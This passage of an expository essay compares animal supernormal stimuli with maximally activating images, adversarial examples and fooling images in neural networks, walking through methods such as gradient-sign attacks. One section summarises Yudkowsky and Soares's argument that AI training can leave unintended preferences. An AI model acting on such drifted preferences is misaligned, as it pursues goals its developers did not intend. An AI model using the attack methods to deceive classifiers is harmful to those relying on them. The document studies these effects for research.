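# Adversarial inputs and maximally activating images as supernormal stimuli for machines

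## Supernormal stimuli in animals, and what would count as one in a machine

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved or was trained. The term comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that some birds and fish responded more vigorously to painted dummies than to the natural stimuli. Researchers have since found something similar in artificial neural networks. When they search for the image or text that makes a trained network respond most strongly, they often find one unlike anything in the network's training data.

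Whether the machine cases count as supernormal stimuli is disputed. A network may respond to a strange input because it misidentifies it. Or it may represent the input accurately enough and still favour it. In that case, its developers have built a system with a preference that nobody intended, and improving its perception will not remove that preference.

### The gull chick, the banded rod and the giant egg

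A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the pecks induce the parent to regurgitate food. Chicks do this without practice, and they respond to only a few features of what they see, which Tinbergen called "sign stimuli". Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reviewed the early evidence, including a test by the ornithologist Goethe in which two chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red patch and 26 times at one with an all-yellow bill.

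Two years later Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck published the experiment that made the phenomenon famous. They showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and compared how strongly the chicks pecked. The chicks pecked more strongly at models with a long, narrow bill than at lifelike ones. They responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, even though it hardly resembled a head.

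Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the rod's advantage statistically. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, using a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm. In one trial, 31 incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old on average, gave the rod 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds and a card model of a head in profile 17.1. In another, 22 chicks gave the rod 20.9 pecks and the head 10.4. A further 22 chicks gave the rod 22.0 and the head 20.1, a difference that was not significant. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a ceiling once enough of the rod's features are present, but the plain head in that last trial had none of the added features and still scored high. Carry-over may partly explain its score. Tinbergen had warned that a strong dummy leaves an animal aroused for some minutes and so inflates the response to a weak dummy shown soon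 afterwards, and most of the objects in that trial were strong ones. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the set-up.

Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the model head one at a time. White stripes alone raised the peck count from 10.4 to 17.1, and a red bill alone raised it to 13.9, while extra length or thinness had little effect. The separate gains sum to 10.95 pecks, close to the 10.5 by which the complete rod beat the head. Chicks preferred some features to be exaggerated beyond those of the natural bill, but only up to a point. They pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm wide and less at rods of 1 mm or 12 mm.

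Why chicks respond supernormally to the rod is less clear. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a crouching chick first sees the bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin, like the rod. But Ross-Smith's card model of the underside drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the profile did, and chicks of gull species without a red patch also respond supernormally. She found somewhat more support for the idea that the rod appeals to an inborn food preference, since young gulls eat reddish, segmented worms. In 1981 experiments that she recounts, Conover and Miller noticed that chicks peeped at model heads but stayed nearly silent in front of rods, even while pecking hard, and concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the response is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

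A better-known correction concerns the red patch. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, reports that Tinbergen left his original data sheets and models in Leiden. She also reproduces the abstract of an essay in which ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's later accounts departed from those data. In the original figures, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen attributed this to having presented the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the numbers. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas, and also ran the version with equal presentations that Tinbergen had described but never carried out. Chicks pecked most at the red patch only when the models were presented equally often, because they lost interest in the model they saw most. This supported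 Tinbergen's conclusion, though he had reached it partly by intuition.

In the other standard example, Tinbergen described an oystercatcher, a wading bird, that tried to brood a giant dummy egg in preference to its own. Here the experimenter records which egg the bird chooses, whereas with gull chicks the measure is the rate of pecking. Later work on gulls was more systematic. *Baerends' eggs*, from the University of Groningen, recounts how Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs, also made square, glass and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a colony on the island of Terschelling. The birds responded to shape and size but paid little attention to dots and colour. Tinbergen had reported much the same about colour, except that herring gulls threw red eggs out of the nest.

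Whether an exaggerated signal is supernormal depends on how a particular receiver responds when tested. Biologists have long cited the loud begging of cuckoo chicks as a natural example of a supernormal stimulus. But a 2025 playback experiment, *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, found that barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom parasitize, did not feed their young more often when they heard the calls, and that the males fed them less.

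### A small network with the same bias

*Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (Enquist and Arak, 1993) reports an early artificial counterpart. Enquist and Arak wanted to explain why female birds favour males with extravagant ornaments. According to a press account, Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input to a simple network represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. A procedure that mimicked natural selection trained the networks to recognize the signal. The trained networks responded most to exaggerated versions of it.

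Suppose a network is trained to respond to 10 cm tails but not to 5 cm tails. It can learn to do this by responding more strongly to longer tails, which makes its response to a 20 cm tail stronger still. Training doesn't correct that response because it includes no 20 cm tails. When animals acquire this bias through learning, psychologists call it peak shift, and some biologists think peak shift and the supernormal response are the same phenomenon.

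Enquist and Arak used a very simple network and a very simple bird, so their result is weak evidence about real brains. It does show that a preference for exaggeration needs no purpose of its own, because it can arise as a by-product of the ability to tell two things apart.

### How to search for an extreme input

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, x, which for a picture are the brightnesses of the pixels. A unit is one small step in the formula. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The chicks' response to stripes, redness and length was roughly a weighted sum of this kind. A score, s(x), is any single number a researcher chooses to read off the network, such as the output of one unit or the network's confidence that a picture shows a dog. The gradient,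 ∇s(x), lists, for each number in x, the rate at which the score would rise if that number alone went up slightly.

Training uses gradients to change the weights. Input optimization leaves the weights alone and changes the input, step by step, by the rule

x ← x + η∇s(x)

where the arrow means "replace x by" and η, the step size, is a small positive number. Take a score with only two inputs, s(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂. Its gradient is (3, −2) everywhere. Starting from x = (1, 1), where the score is 1, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.8), where the score is 2.3. The next step brings it to 3.6, and so on without end. In a real network the slope changes from place to place, and limits on pixel values eventually stop the climb, but nothing in the rule holds x near a real picture.

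Ross-Smith's trials with rods of seven widths were the same kind of search, done by hand along one dimension. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 dimensions, and a computer can follow the slope in all of them at once. The image that most strongly activates a network may look stranger than a gull's strongest known stimulus, simply because nobody has been able to search the gull's responses as thoroughly.

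### Sucralose and ice cream

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use human taste to argue that something of this kind will happen with the goals of advanced AI. Natural selection rewarded human ancestors for obtaining energy, so energy was the training target, the term used here for whatever a training process or natural selection rewarded. But selection left people with a taste for sweetness and fat, which went along with energy in the foods then available. Once people could manufacture new foods, satisfying that taste no longer reliably meant obtaining energy. People make ice cream, which resembles nothing in the ancestral diet, and they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which satisfies the taste but supplies no calories. Someone who knew only that selection had rewarded calories would have had little chance of predicting either.

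Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to AI training, which also rewards results and leaves behind whatever internal preferences happened to produce them. An AI with more options than it had in training may then favour things that nobody intended. The human example proves that preferences can diverge in this way, but one case cannot establish how often training will produce such a divergence or how large it will be, and critics of the analogy focus on this limitation.

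Ice cream is a supernormal stimulus in Tinbergen's sense because it concentrates rewarded features beyond what is found in nature. A drink with sucralose illustrates a different point, that a taste can be triggered without the sugar it evolved to detect. The drink need not be sweeter than ripe fruit, and the response to it may be no stronger than usual.

### Perception and evaluation

To sort the cases it helps to write a score as two operations in sequence:

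s(x) = v(p(x))

Here p maps the input to a representation, and v evaluates that representation. The formula separates the two steps for convenience, and a gull's brain or a network need not contain two corresponding parts.

An extreme score can come from an error in p. On this misperception reading, the system mistakes the input for something else, and v responds correctly to p's mistaken representation. On the superstimulus reading, the extreme score comes from v itself, because the input is what the system's learned preferences favour most, even when p represents it correctly. The readings lead to different expectations about more capable systems. Better perception should reduce errors in p, but it would not fix a fault in v, and greater competence would make a system with that fault more successful at getting what it favours.

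Four tests bear on which reading fits a given case.

- Range: does the response exceed the natural range, meaning the span of responses that real, unoptimized inputs produce?
- Exaggeration: does the input exaggerate something that training rewarded?
- Correct perception: does the preference survive when the system represents the input correctly?
- Seeking: does the system go after the input when it can choose?

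A stimulus is supernormal if it passes the range and exaggeration tests, but a case can pass both under either reading. The correct perception test distinguishes the two readings. The seeking test adds evidence that a preference guides behaviour and is not just a large number somewhere in a calculation. This test does not apply to a network that only labels pictures, because such a network does not choose anything.

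The gull chick passes the range test with a reservation, because the rod beat a card head and Tinbergen himself insisted that a model's power can only be established by comparison with the live animal. The evidence on exaggeration is mixed. The parent's bill has red on it, but the rod's white stripes produced most of the effect, and no large white-headed gull has them. The rod therefore exaggerates something rewarded only if its resemblance to a worm is part of its appeal. Nobody has shown that the chick would still prefer the rod if it perceived it correctly. A day-old chick may mistake the rod for a bill or a worm. The evidence for seeking is weak. When ten of Ross-Smith's chicks were offered a striped and a plain red strip side by side, they gave the striped one about 16 pecks and the plain one between one and two. They clearly preferred the striped strip, but they hardly had to search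 for it. On balance, the misperception reading fits the chick at least as well as the other.

The dieter's case is almost the reverse. The response to sucralose may lie well inside the natural range, and the input exaggerates sweetness only if the manufacturer adds a lot of sucralose. But the dieter knows from the label that the drink has no calories, likes it anyway and buys more. Knowing what the drink is doesn't weaken the preference, and for someone who wants to lose weight it is a reason to buy. This makes the dieter a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares than the gull would be.

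### Where the split is unclear

Even the dieter's case depends on where we draw the line between p and v. The dieter's beliefs are accurate, but the tongue's receptors respond to sucralose much as they do to sugar. Someone who counts the receptors' signal as the representation will conclude that p is wrong after all, and that the dieter's accurate beliefs do not correct it.

We can't tell from s alone whether an extreme score is a preference or a misperception, because different choices of p and v yield the same s. Every extreme score counts as a preference if p passes the input on unchanged and v is the entire network, and as a misperception if p is the entire network and v passes its result on. The distinction is meaningful only if a second behaviour draws on the same representation and can be compared with the first. In Conover and Miller's study, for example, the chicks' failure to call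 is evidence, independent of their pecking, that they did not mistake the rod for a parent.

Tinbergen wrote that an animal under the control of an inborn response reacts to "a bundle of sign stimuli" and not to an object. Male grayling butterflies chase paper models of any colour as though they were females, but prefer yellow and blue when foraging, so they can see colour but do not use it in the mating response. Nestling thrushes look at a moving object held below eye level without gaping, but gape at the same object held higher. If each response has its own short list of triggers, the animal may have no representation of "female" or "parent" that could be right or wrong, and the evidence does not establish that a chick mistakes the rod for a bill.

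Enquist and Arak's networks are the simplest case of the difficulty, because they only turned a tail length into a response. Their response to an overlong tail could be described as a mistake about what a male looks like or as a preference for long tails, and they had no other behaviour that would favour one description. Larger networks provide more evidence, because researchers can examine their internal units and compare several outputs for the same input.

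## Images synthesized to activate a network's units as strongly as possible

A large image network has thousands of units, and training, not the developers, determines what most of them respond to. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can search a collection of photographs for those that activate it most. They can also use input optimization to synthesize an image that activates the unit more strongly than any photograph does. This is called a maximally activating image, or a feature visualization.

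In *Sensory Optimization*, an essay on how people make and understand art, Evans (2019) calls such a picture a superstimulus for the unit. Like the dummies used in animal research, it is simplified, differs from the training data, and causes an intense response. The comparison is fair with respect to strength, but a strong response is easy to obtain, and much of the pictures' appearance comes from choices researchers make during the search.

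### The first searches

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method. Units in a network's first layer take pixels as input, so researchers can display their weights as a picture. Deeper units take their input from other units, so their weights mean little when displayed. Erhan's group therefore started from random pixels and used input optimization to increase a deep unit's activation. After each step, they rescaled the picture to the average length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) of the training pictures. They stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

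The researchers trained their networks on either 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For a given unit, most random starting images led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a deep unit's response could in principle have many separate peaks.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved to a far larger network. It was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design that applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, and its training data were 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. They searched for the picture I that maximizes

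S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the network's score for category c, ‖I‖ is the picture's length, and λ sets how heavily length counts against it. They began with what amounts to the average training picture. The results showed recognizable objects, often with several views or parts of the object in one image.

They maximized a category's raw score rather than the probability the network computes from it, because the probability also rises when other categories' scores fall. Suppose a network has only two categories, "dog" and "cat", and both score 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the cat score drops to −1, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.95, although the picture contains no more evidence of a dog.

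### Why the optimized picture outscores photographs

Consider a unit whose score is just the weighted sum of the pixels. Let its weights form a vector w of length 1, and consider only pictures x of length 100. The unit's score is then

s(x) = w · x = 100 cos θ

where θ is the angle between the picture and the weights. The cosine is 1 when the picture has exactly the same pattern as the weights and 0 when the two are unrelated. A photograph with a cosine of 0.2 scores 20. The picture 100w scores 100, and no other picture of that length scores as much. For first-layer units, as Erhan and colleagues pointed out, the best input is indeed proportional to the weights.

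We can split the photograph into a part along w, which has length 20, and a remainder at right angles to w, which has length √(100² − 20²), or about 98. The remainder contains the background, the lighting and every other feature of the scene, and the unit does not respond to it. Measured by squared length, the part that affects the unit makes up only 4% of the photograph but all of the optimized picture, which lies entirely along w.

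A photograph would score 100 only if it contained the unit's pattern and nothing else, which practically never happens in a space with many dimensions. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, that is about 0.0026, so a random picture would score roughly 0.26. Photographs score much higher because training fits the weights to patterns that photographs contain, but every photograph also contains much besides one unit's pattern.

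A further reason is that learning to tell two things apart not only favours exaggeration, as with Enquist and Arak's overlong tails, but can also leave a unit insensitive to whatever the two have in common. Suppose two numbers describe a picture, the amount of fur and the length of the snout, with cats at (10, 2) and dogs at (10, 4). A unit with weights (0, 1) can tell them apart without responding to fur, which both have in equal amounts. The dog's vector has a length of about 10.8. Among inputs of that length, the unit responds most strongly to (0, 10.8), a long snout with no fur, and this response is 2.7 times its response to the dog.

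Real units are not linear, but they show the same gap. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimized images almost always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activated it most. In the linear example, a tenfold gap would mean the best photographs had a cosine of 0.1. So we should expect optimized images to push nearly any trained unit beyond its natural range, whatever the unit does.

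### What the picture owes to the regularizer

In practice, maximizing activation does not work very well by itself. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google blog post that made these pictures famous, described starting from random noise and adjusting it towards whatever the network classifies as a banana. Bananas appeared only when the researchers also required the picture to have statistics like those of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several further constraints, because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognizable images.

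Such a constraint is called a regularizer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) showed in *Feature Visualization* what happens without one. The search produces what they call "a kind of neural network optical illusion", a picture full of high-frequency noise to which the network responds strongly. If the search runs long enough, traces of what the unit detects in photographs also appear, but the noise dominates. They do not fully understand where the noise comes from, but part of the cause seems to be that many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring values to save computation, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

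The early work's limits on length did little to prevent this, since an image of modest length can still be pure noise. Olah and colleagues divide the stronger regularizers into three families.

A frequency penalty reduces the noise directly. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program can subtract a penalty for every difference between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture a little at each step. Both methods weaken the fine waves that make up the noise, but they also weaken real edges, which contain fine waves too.

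With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel loses its effect when the picture moves, but a snout still activates the unit after moving a few pixels. Changes that increase the activation under many of these transformations therefore accumulate over the steps, while the others largely cancel out.

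The third approach uses a learned image prior. The researcher trains a second network to generate realistic pictures and searches only among its outputs. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah's group concede that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which came from the prior.

The researchers' own procedure ran for 2,560 steps. Each step shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The procedure also adjusted waves instead of pixels, rescaled so that broad and fine waves started out equally strong. Using waves made the pictures look much better and take shape sooner, but the researchers could not tell whether it only sped up the search or led to a different peak in activation.

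Much of the content of these images still comes from the network. When Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google optimized images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, which a smoothness constraint alone would not produce. They suggest that the training images may never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. They also ran a variant, now known as Deep Dream, that amplifies whatever is already active in a chosen layer, so that a cloud slightly like a bird gradually becomes a detailed bird. The content again depends on the training data. Evans notes that networks trained on ImageNet, which has 120 breeds of dog, mostly produce dogs, while networks trained on pictures of places produce arches and windows.

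Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search early, once the activation reached the level that photographs produce. The resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly showed anything meaningful. Even with Olah's regularizers, then, the recognizable pictures produced activations far outside the natural range.

### Several resolutions at once, and text

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produced natural-looking pictures without a learned prior. It used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which converts each picture or piece of text into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. The search maximizes the cosine between a picture's embedding and that of a description, such as one of a volcanic eruption in Iceland. It works the same way as a search that maximizes one unit's activation, but the score measures how well the picture matches a whole description.

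What they changed was how to write the picture down:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ))

Each Pᵣ is a picture r pixels on a side, with r ranging from 1 to 224. "Resize" enlarges it to 224 pixels on a side, and the tanh function keeps the final brightness between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the pictures together for 100 steps, adding noise and random shifts.

When the researchers adjusted the pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts, noise and several CLIP models at once produced some structure, but the picture became coherent only when they also used multiple resolutions. The strength of its spatial frequency components then fell with frequency as it does in photographs.

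The method changes which patterns grow first, but it rules none out, because the finest layer could draw any picture on its own, including noise. A single number in the coarsest layer shifts the brightness of all 50,176 pixels in one colour, so many small gradients add up to a large one and broad structure grows quickly. Fine noise gets no such boost, though it would still score well if the search reached it.

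Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained only to match or classify pictures contain much more information about how things look than the earlier noise suggested. Their pictures support this, although the method still requires manual adjustment. The researchers gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the target because the pictures otherwise tended to spell out the description. Penalizing fine noise would not remove this text, since written words are smooth and legible. Some CLIP models also produced especially poor pictures, for no obvious reason.

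These results show that noise and a plausible photograph can activate a network almost equally strongly, and which one a researcher sees depends on the search. It is therefore misleading to speak of *the* picture that a network responds to most.

The same kind of search can look for text that strongly activates a language model's internal units. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so a program can't change it in small steps as it can the pixels of an image. It can instead use the gradient to shortlist promising replacement tokens, try them and keep the best. Without a constraint, the search tends to find gibberish. A penalty on text that a language model rates as improbable can serve the same purpose as the smoothness penalty for images, but here too it is unclear how much of the result comes from the constraint.

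### What people can predict from the pictures

Olah and colleagues argued that optimizing an image separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, for example, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. If they are right, people who study the optimized images should be good at predicting how the unit will respond to a new image.

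Borowski and colleagues tested this on channels, which are sets of units that apply the same weights at different places in a picture. In their first experiment, ten people with some expertise saw nine pictures that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. They then judged which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Over 45 channels, they chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing optimized pictures and 92% after seeing photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.

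In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, participants answered correctly 72% of the time with optimized pictures and 91% with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating picture, accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not score significantly higher on channels the researchers had picked for their clarity than on random ones.

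Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage as examples, because the participants were also judging photographs. Borowski's group reply that people want explanations of how networks treat natural inputs. For the comparison with supernormal stimuli, the 82% matters more than the gap. A picture that activates a channel ten times as strongly as any photograph still tells people a lot about which photographs activate it, so the picture and those photographs must have something in common. However, the task was fairly easy, since the photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's response. The optimized pictures were also all made with Olah's regularizers, so participants never had to predict anything from the noisy pictures that optimization produces without them.

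Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of photographs that strongly activate a unit, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one version, the square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants had to say which version activated the unit more. With 50 online participants in each condition, accuracy was 60% without examples and about 67% with optimized pictures as examples. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and optimized pictures all worked about as well, so there was no sign that optimized pictures gave the special insight into causes that Olah's group had hoped for.

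### What a maximum leaves open

In both experiments people had to learn from the pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested instead whether a network processes optimized pictures the way it processes photographs. They compared the activations caused by pictures optimized for each category of a standard network, Inception-V1, with those caused by photographs, in every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories. Optimized pictures scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimized cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza does. The similarity rose only in the last third.

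Some difference in the earliest layers is expected, because optimized pictures have unusual colours and textures. But the difference persists in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The final unit responds strongly to both the optimized picture and a real cat, but largely through different routes in the network.

Geirhos's team also showed that a network's behaviour on photographs barely constrains its extreme responses. They added filters to one layer of a network that have no effect while a unit's activation stays within the range that photographs produce. In the linear example, this would be an extra term that is zero until the score passes 20 and then grows with the presence of some unrelated pattern. Photographs never trigger this term, but a search that climbs past 20 does, and then follows the unrelated pattern. All 512 units in the altered layer produced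 nearly the same optimized picture, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

Ordinary training is not expected to build such a filter, and it does not prevent odd behaviour in that region, just as nothing corrected the response to a 20 cm tail.

Their mathematical results show more generally that if we know only where a function has its maximum and minimum, and its values there, we usually cannot predict its value anywhere else. This is true even of a weighted sum of two pixels whose brightness can range from 0 to 1. With weights of either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), the sum has its maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and its minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), the first pair of weights gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

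In the earlier linear example, the best picture revealed the weights completely because the limit applied to the length of the whole picture, treated as a vector. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best picture reveals only the sign of each weight. So even for the simplest possible unit, what we learn from its maximum depends on which limit the experimenter chose.

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network, alongside photographs, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. That seems right, because people did learn something from the pictures in both experiments. The three studies have three researchers in common and relied mainly on one network design and one visualization method, so results from other groups and newer networks would be especially informative.

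### Activation is not preference

Optimized images pass the range test more decisively than the gull's red rod did. But images optimized for nearly any trained unit would pass it, so we learn very little about a particular unit from the result.

It is harder to say whether these images exaggerate something that training rewarded. Training rewarded correct labels and shaped the inner units only as a means to that. The dumbbell's arms seem to be an example of such exaggeration, because arms helped to predict the label and the search reproduced them. The 82% in Borowski's experiment also suggests that the images intensify features to which the units respond in photographs. However, the clean outlines and smooth surfaces that make an image look like a caricature come partly from the regularizer. Without it, the activation remains high but the image becomes noise. The noise might exaggerate fine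 patterns that help to predict labels in real photographs, but these experiments do not show that.

The correct perception test hardly applies to an inner unit, because the unit's activation is part of how the network represents the picture. There is no separate evaluation that could favour the picture after the network has represented it correctly. A category score is closer to an evaluation, but it is meant to indicate what the picture shows, so a very high "dog" score for something that is not a dog looks like an error. The differences that Geirhos's team found in the middle layers complicate this a little, because they mean that the network represents an optimized cat differently from a real one. But a classifier has no second behaviour to compare, so we have no grounds for saying that it recognizes the picture as artificial and favours it anyway.

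The researchers, not the network, seek out these images. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe Deep Dream as an instruction to the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!", in which "I" refers to the researchers.

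## Adversarial examples and fooling images

Input optimization can also start with an ordinary photograph and stop after a change too small for people to notice. An adversarial example is a photograph that a network misclassifies after such a change. A fooling image is unrecognizable to people, but a network classifies it with high confidence. Some of the patterns behind both kinds of mistake also predict the labels of ordinary photographs, and training reinforces the use of any pattern that does, so these mistakes are not all plain errors of perception.

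### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that solves

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the label the network gives and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a real network. They therefore minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the label l, and varied the weighting until they found a small change that worked.

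The method succeeded on every network and picture tested. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes reduce accuracy far less than adversarial ones. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after the researchers added so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

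The examples also transferred between networks. Those made for one digit classifier caused a smaller one to err 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. Some also fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so not all of them could result from one network's particular weights. Szegedy and colleagues described them as "pockets" in the space of images that random sampling would almost never hit.

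### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs. Raise each input by a small amount ε if its weight is positive, and lower it by ε if its weight is negative. Input i then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. Every contribution is positive, so the total change is

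Δs = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where m is the average absolute weight. A colour picture 224 pixels square has n = 150,528 values. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, each value contributes only 0.0001, but together they move the score by about 15. If the network converts the score to a probability by the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a move from −7.5 to 7.5 takes the probability from below 0.1% to above 99.9%.

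With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical change is ε·m·√n, or about 0.04. The aligned change is √n times as large, or 388 times here, which is why a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a faint pattern.

Goodfellow's group argued that a deep network, though not a weighted sum, behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. In their best-known example, a network that had correctly classified a panda labelled the altered picture a gibbon.

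The test on handwritten digits used ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. A simple linear classifier misjudged 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network misjudged 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, with ε = 0.1, another network misjudged 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

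If the linear account is right, adversarial examples fill broad regions, because their effect depends on the direction of the change rather than the exact point it reaches. The account also helps explain why they transfer between networks, since networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights.

The same account links adversarial examples to the exaggerated tails that Enquist and Arak's networks responded to strongly, since a linear unit's response also keeps growing as inputs move beyond its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared linear units with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only near a learned point. An RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. But RBF networks are hard to train for difficult tasks, and Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the properties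 that make modern networks easy to train also make them easy to fool.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a photograph and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Small contributions can still add up in a function that bends, but the linear formula cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

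### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement that the image stay close to a photograph. For each category, their program kept the picture that had so far received the highest confidence from a network. It repeatedly made random changes to one of these pictures and kept the result in any category where it scored higher than the current one.

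Within 50 rounds, the program found noise patterns that a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence. It was less successful on ImageNet. When it altered pixels independently, the median confidence across 1,000 categories was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 categories reached 99%. When it instead evolved formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

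For comparison, the median confidence was 86.7% for real photographs that the network classified correctly, and 60.3% for all 50,000 test photographs. The typical fooling image therefore produces about the same confidence as a correctly classified photograph. However, confidence cannot exceed 100%, so it is a poor measure of how far a response is outside the natural range. The raw scores have no upper limit, and Goodfellow's group found that they become extreme as an input moves further in an adversarial direction.

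Many of the patterned images contain recognizable features of their category. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. In many of the images that repeated an element, removing the extra copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. This is evidence of exaggeration, in which the image repeats a feature that distinguishes the category in photographs and the network responds more strongly as a result. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier needs only to separate categories and need not learn what a typical member looks like, so its training does not penalize high confidence in an image that repeats a feature far more often than a real object would.

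Goodfellow's group replied that the elaborate search was unnecessary. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, which gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They argued that the rich patterns in Nguyen's pictures came from the way the program drew them. The regularizers used in feature visualization raise the same difficulty, since they can also add patterns to an image. The effect of removing repeated elements suggests that the content matters too, but the noise results show that an image can fool a network without such patterns.

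Nguyen's group retrained the networks with fooling images as a category of their own. For the digit classifier, 15 rounds of this did not prevent new fooling images. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network had partly learned to recognize the style of the program's pictures. It put 64% of a set of recognizable pictures drawn by the same kind of formula into the new category.

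### Training a network on wrong labels

Small changes add up, which explains how a faint pattern can change a score by a large amount, but not why networks depend on such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this dependence to the data.

They consider pictures x with a label y of either +1 or −1, and define a feature f as any number computed from a picture, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

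E[y·f(x)] > 0

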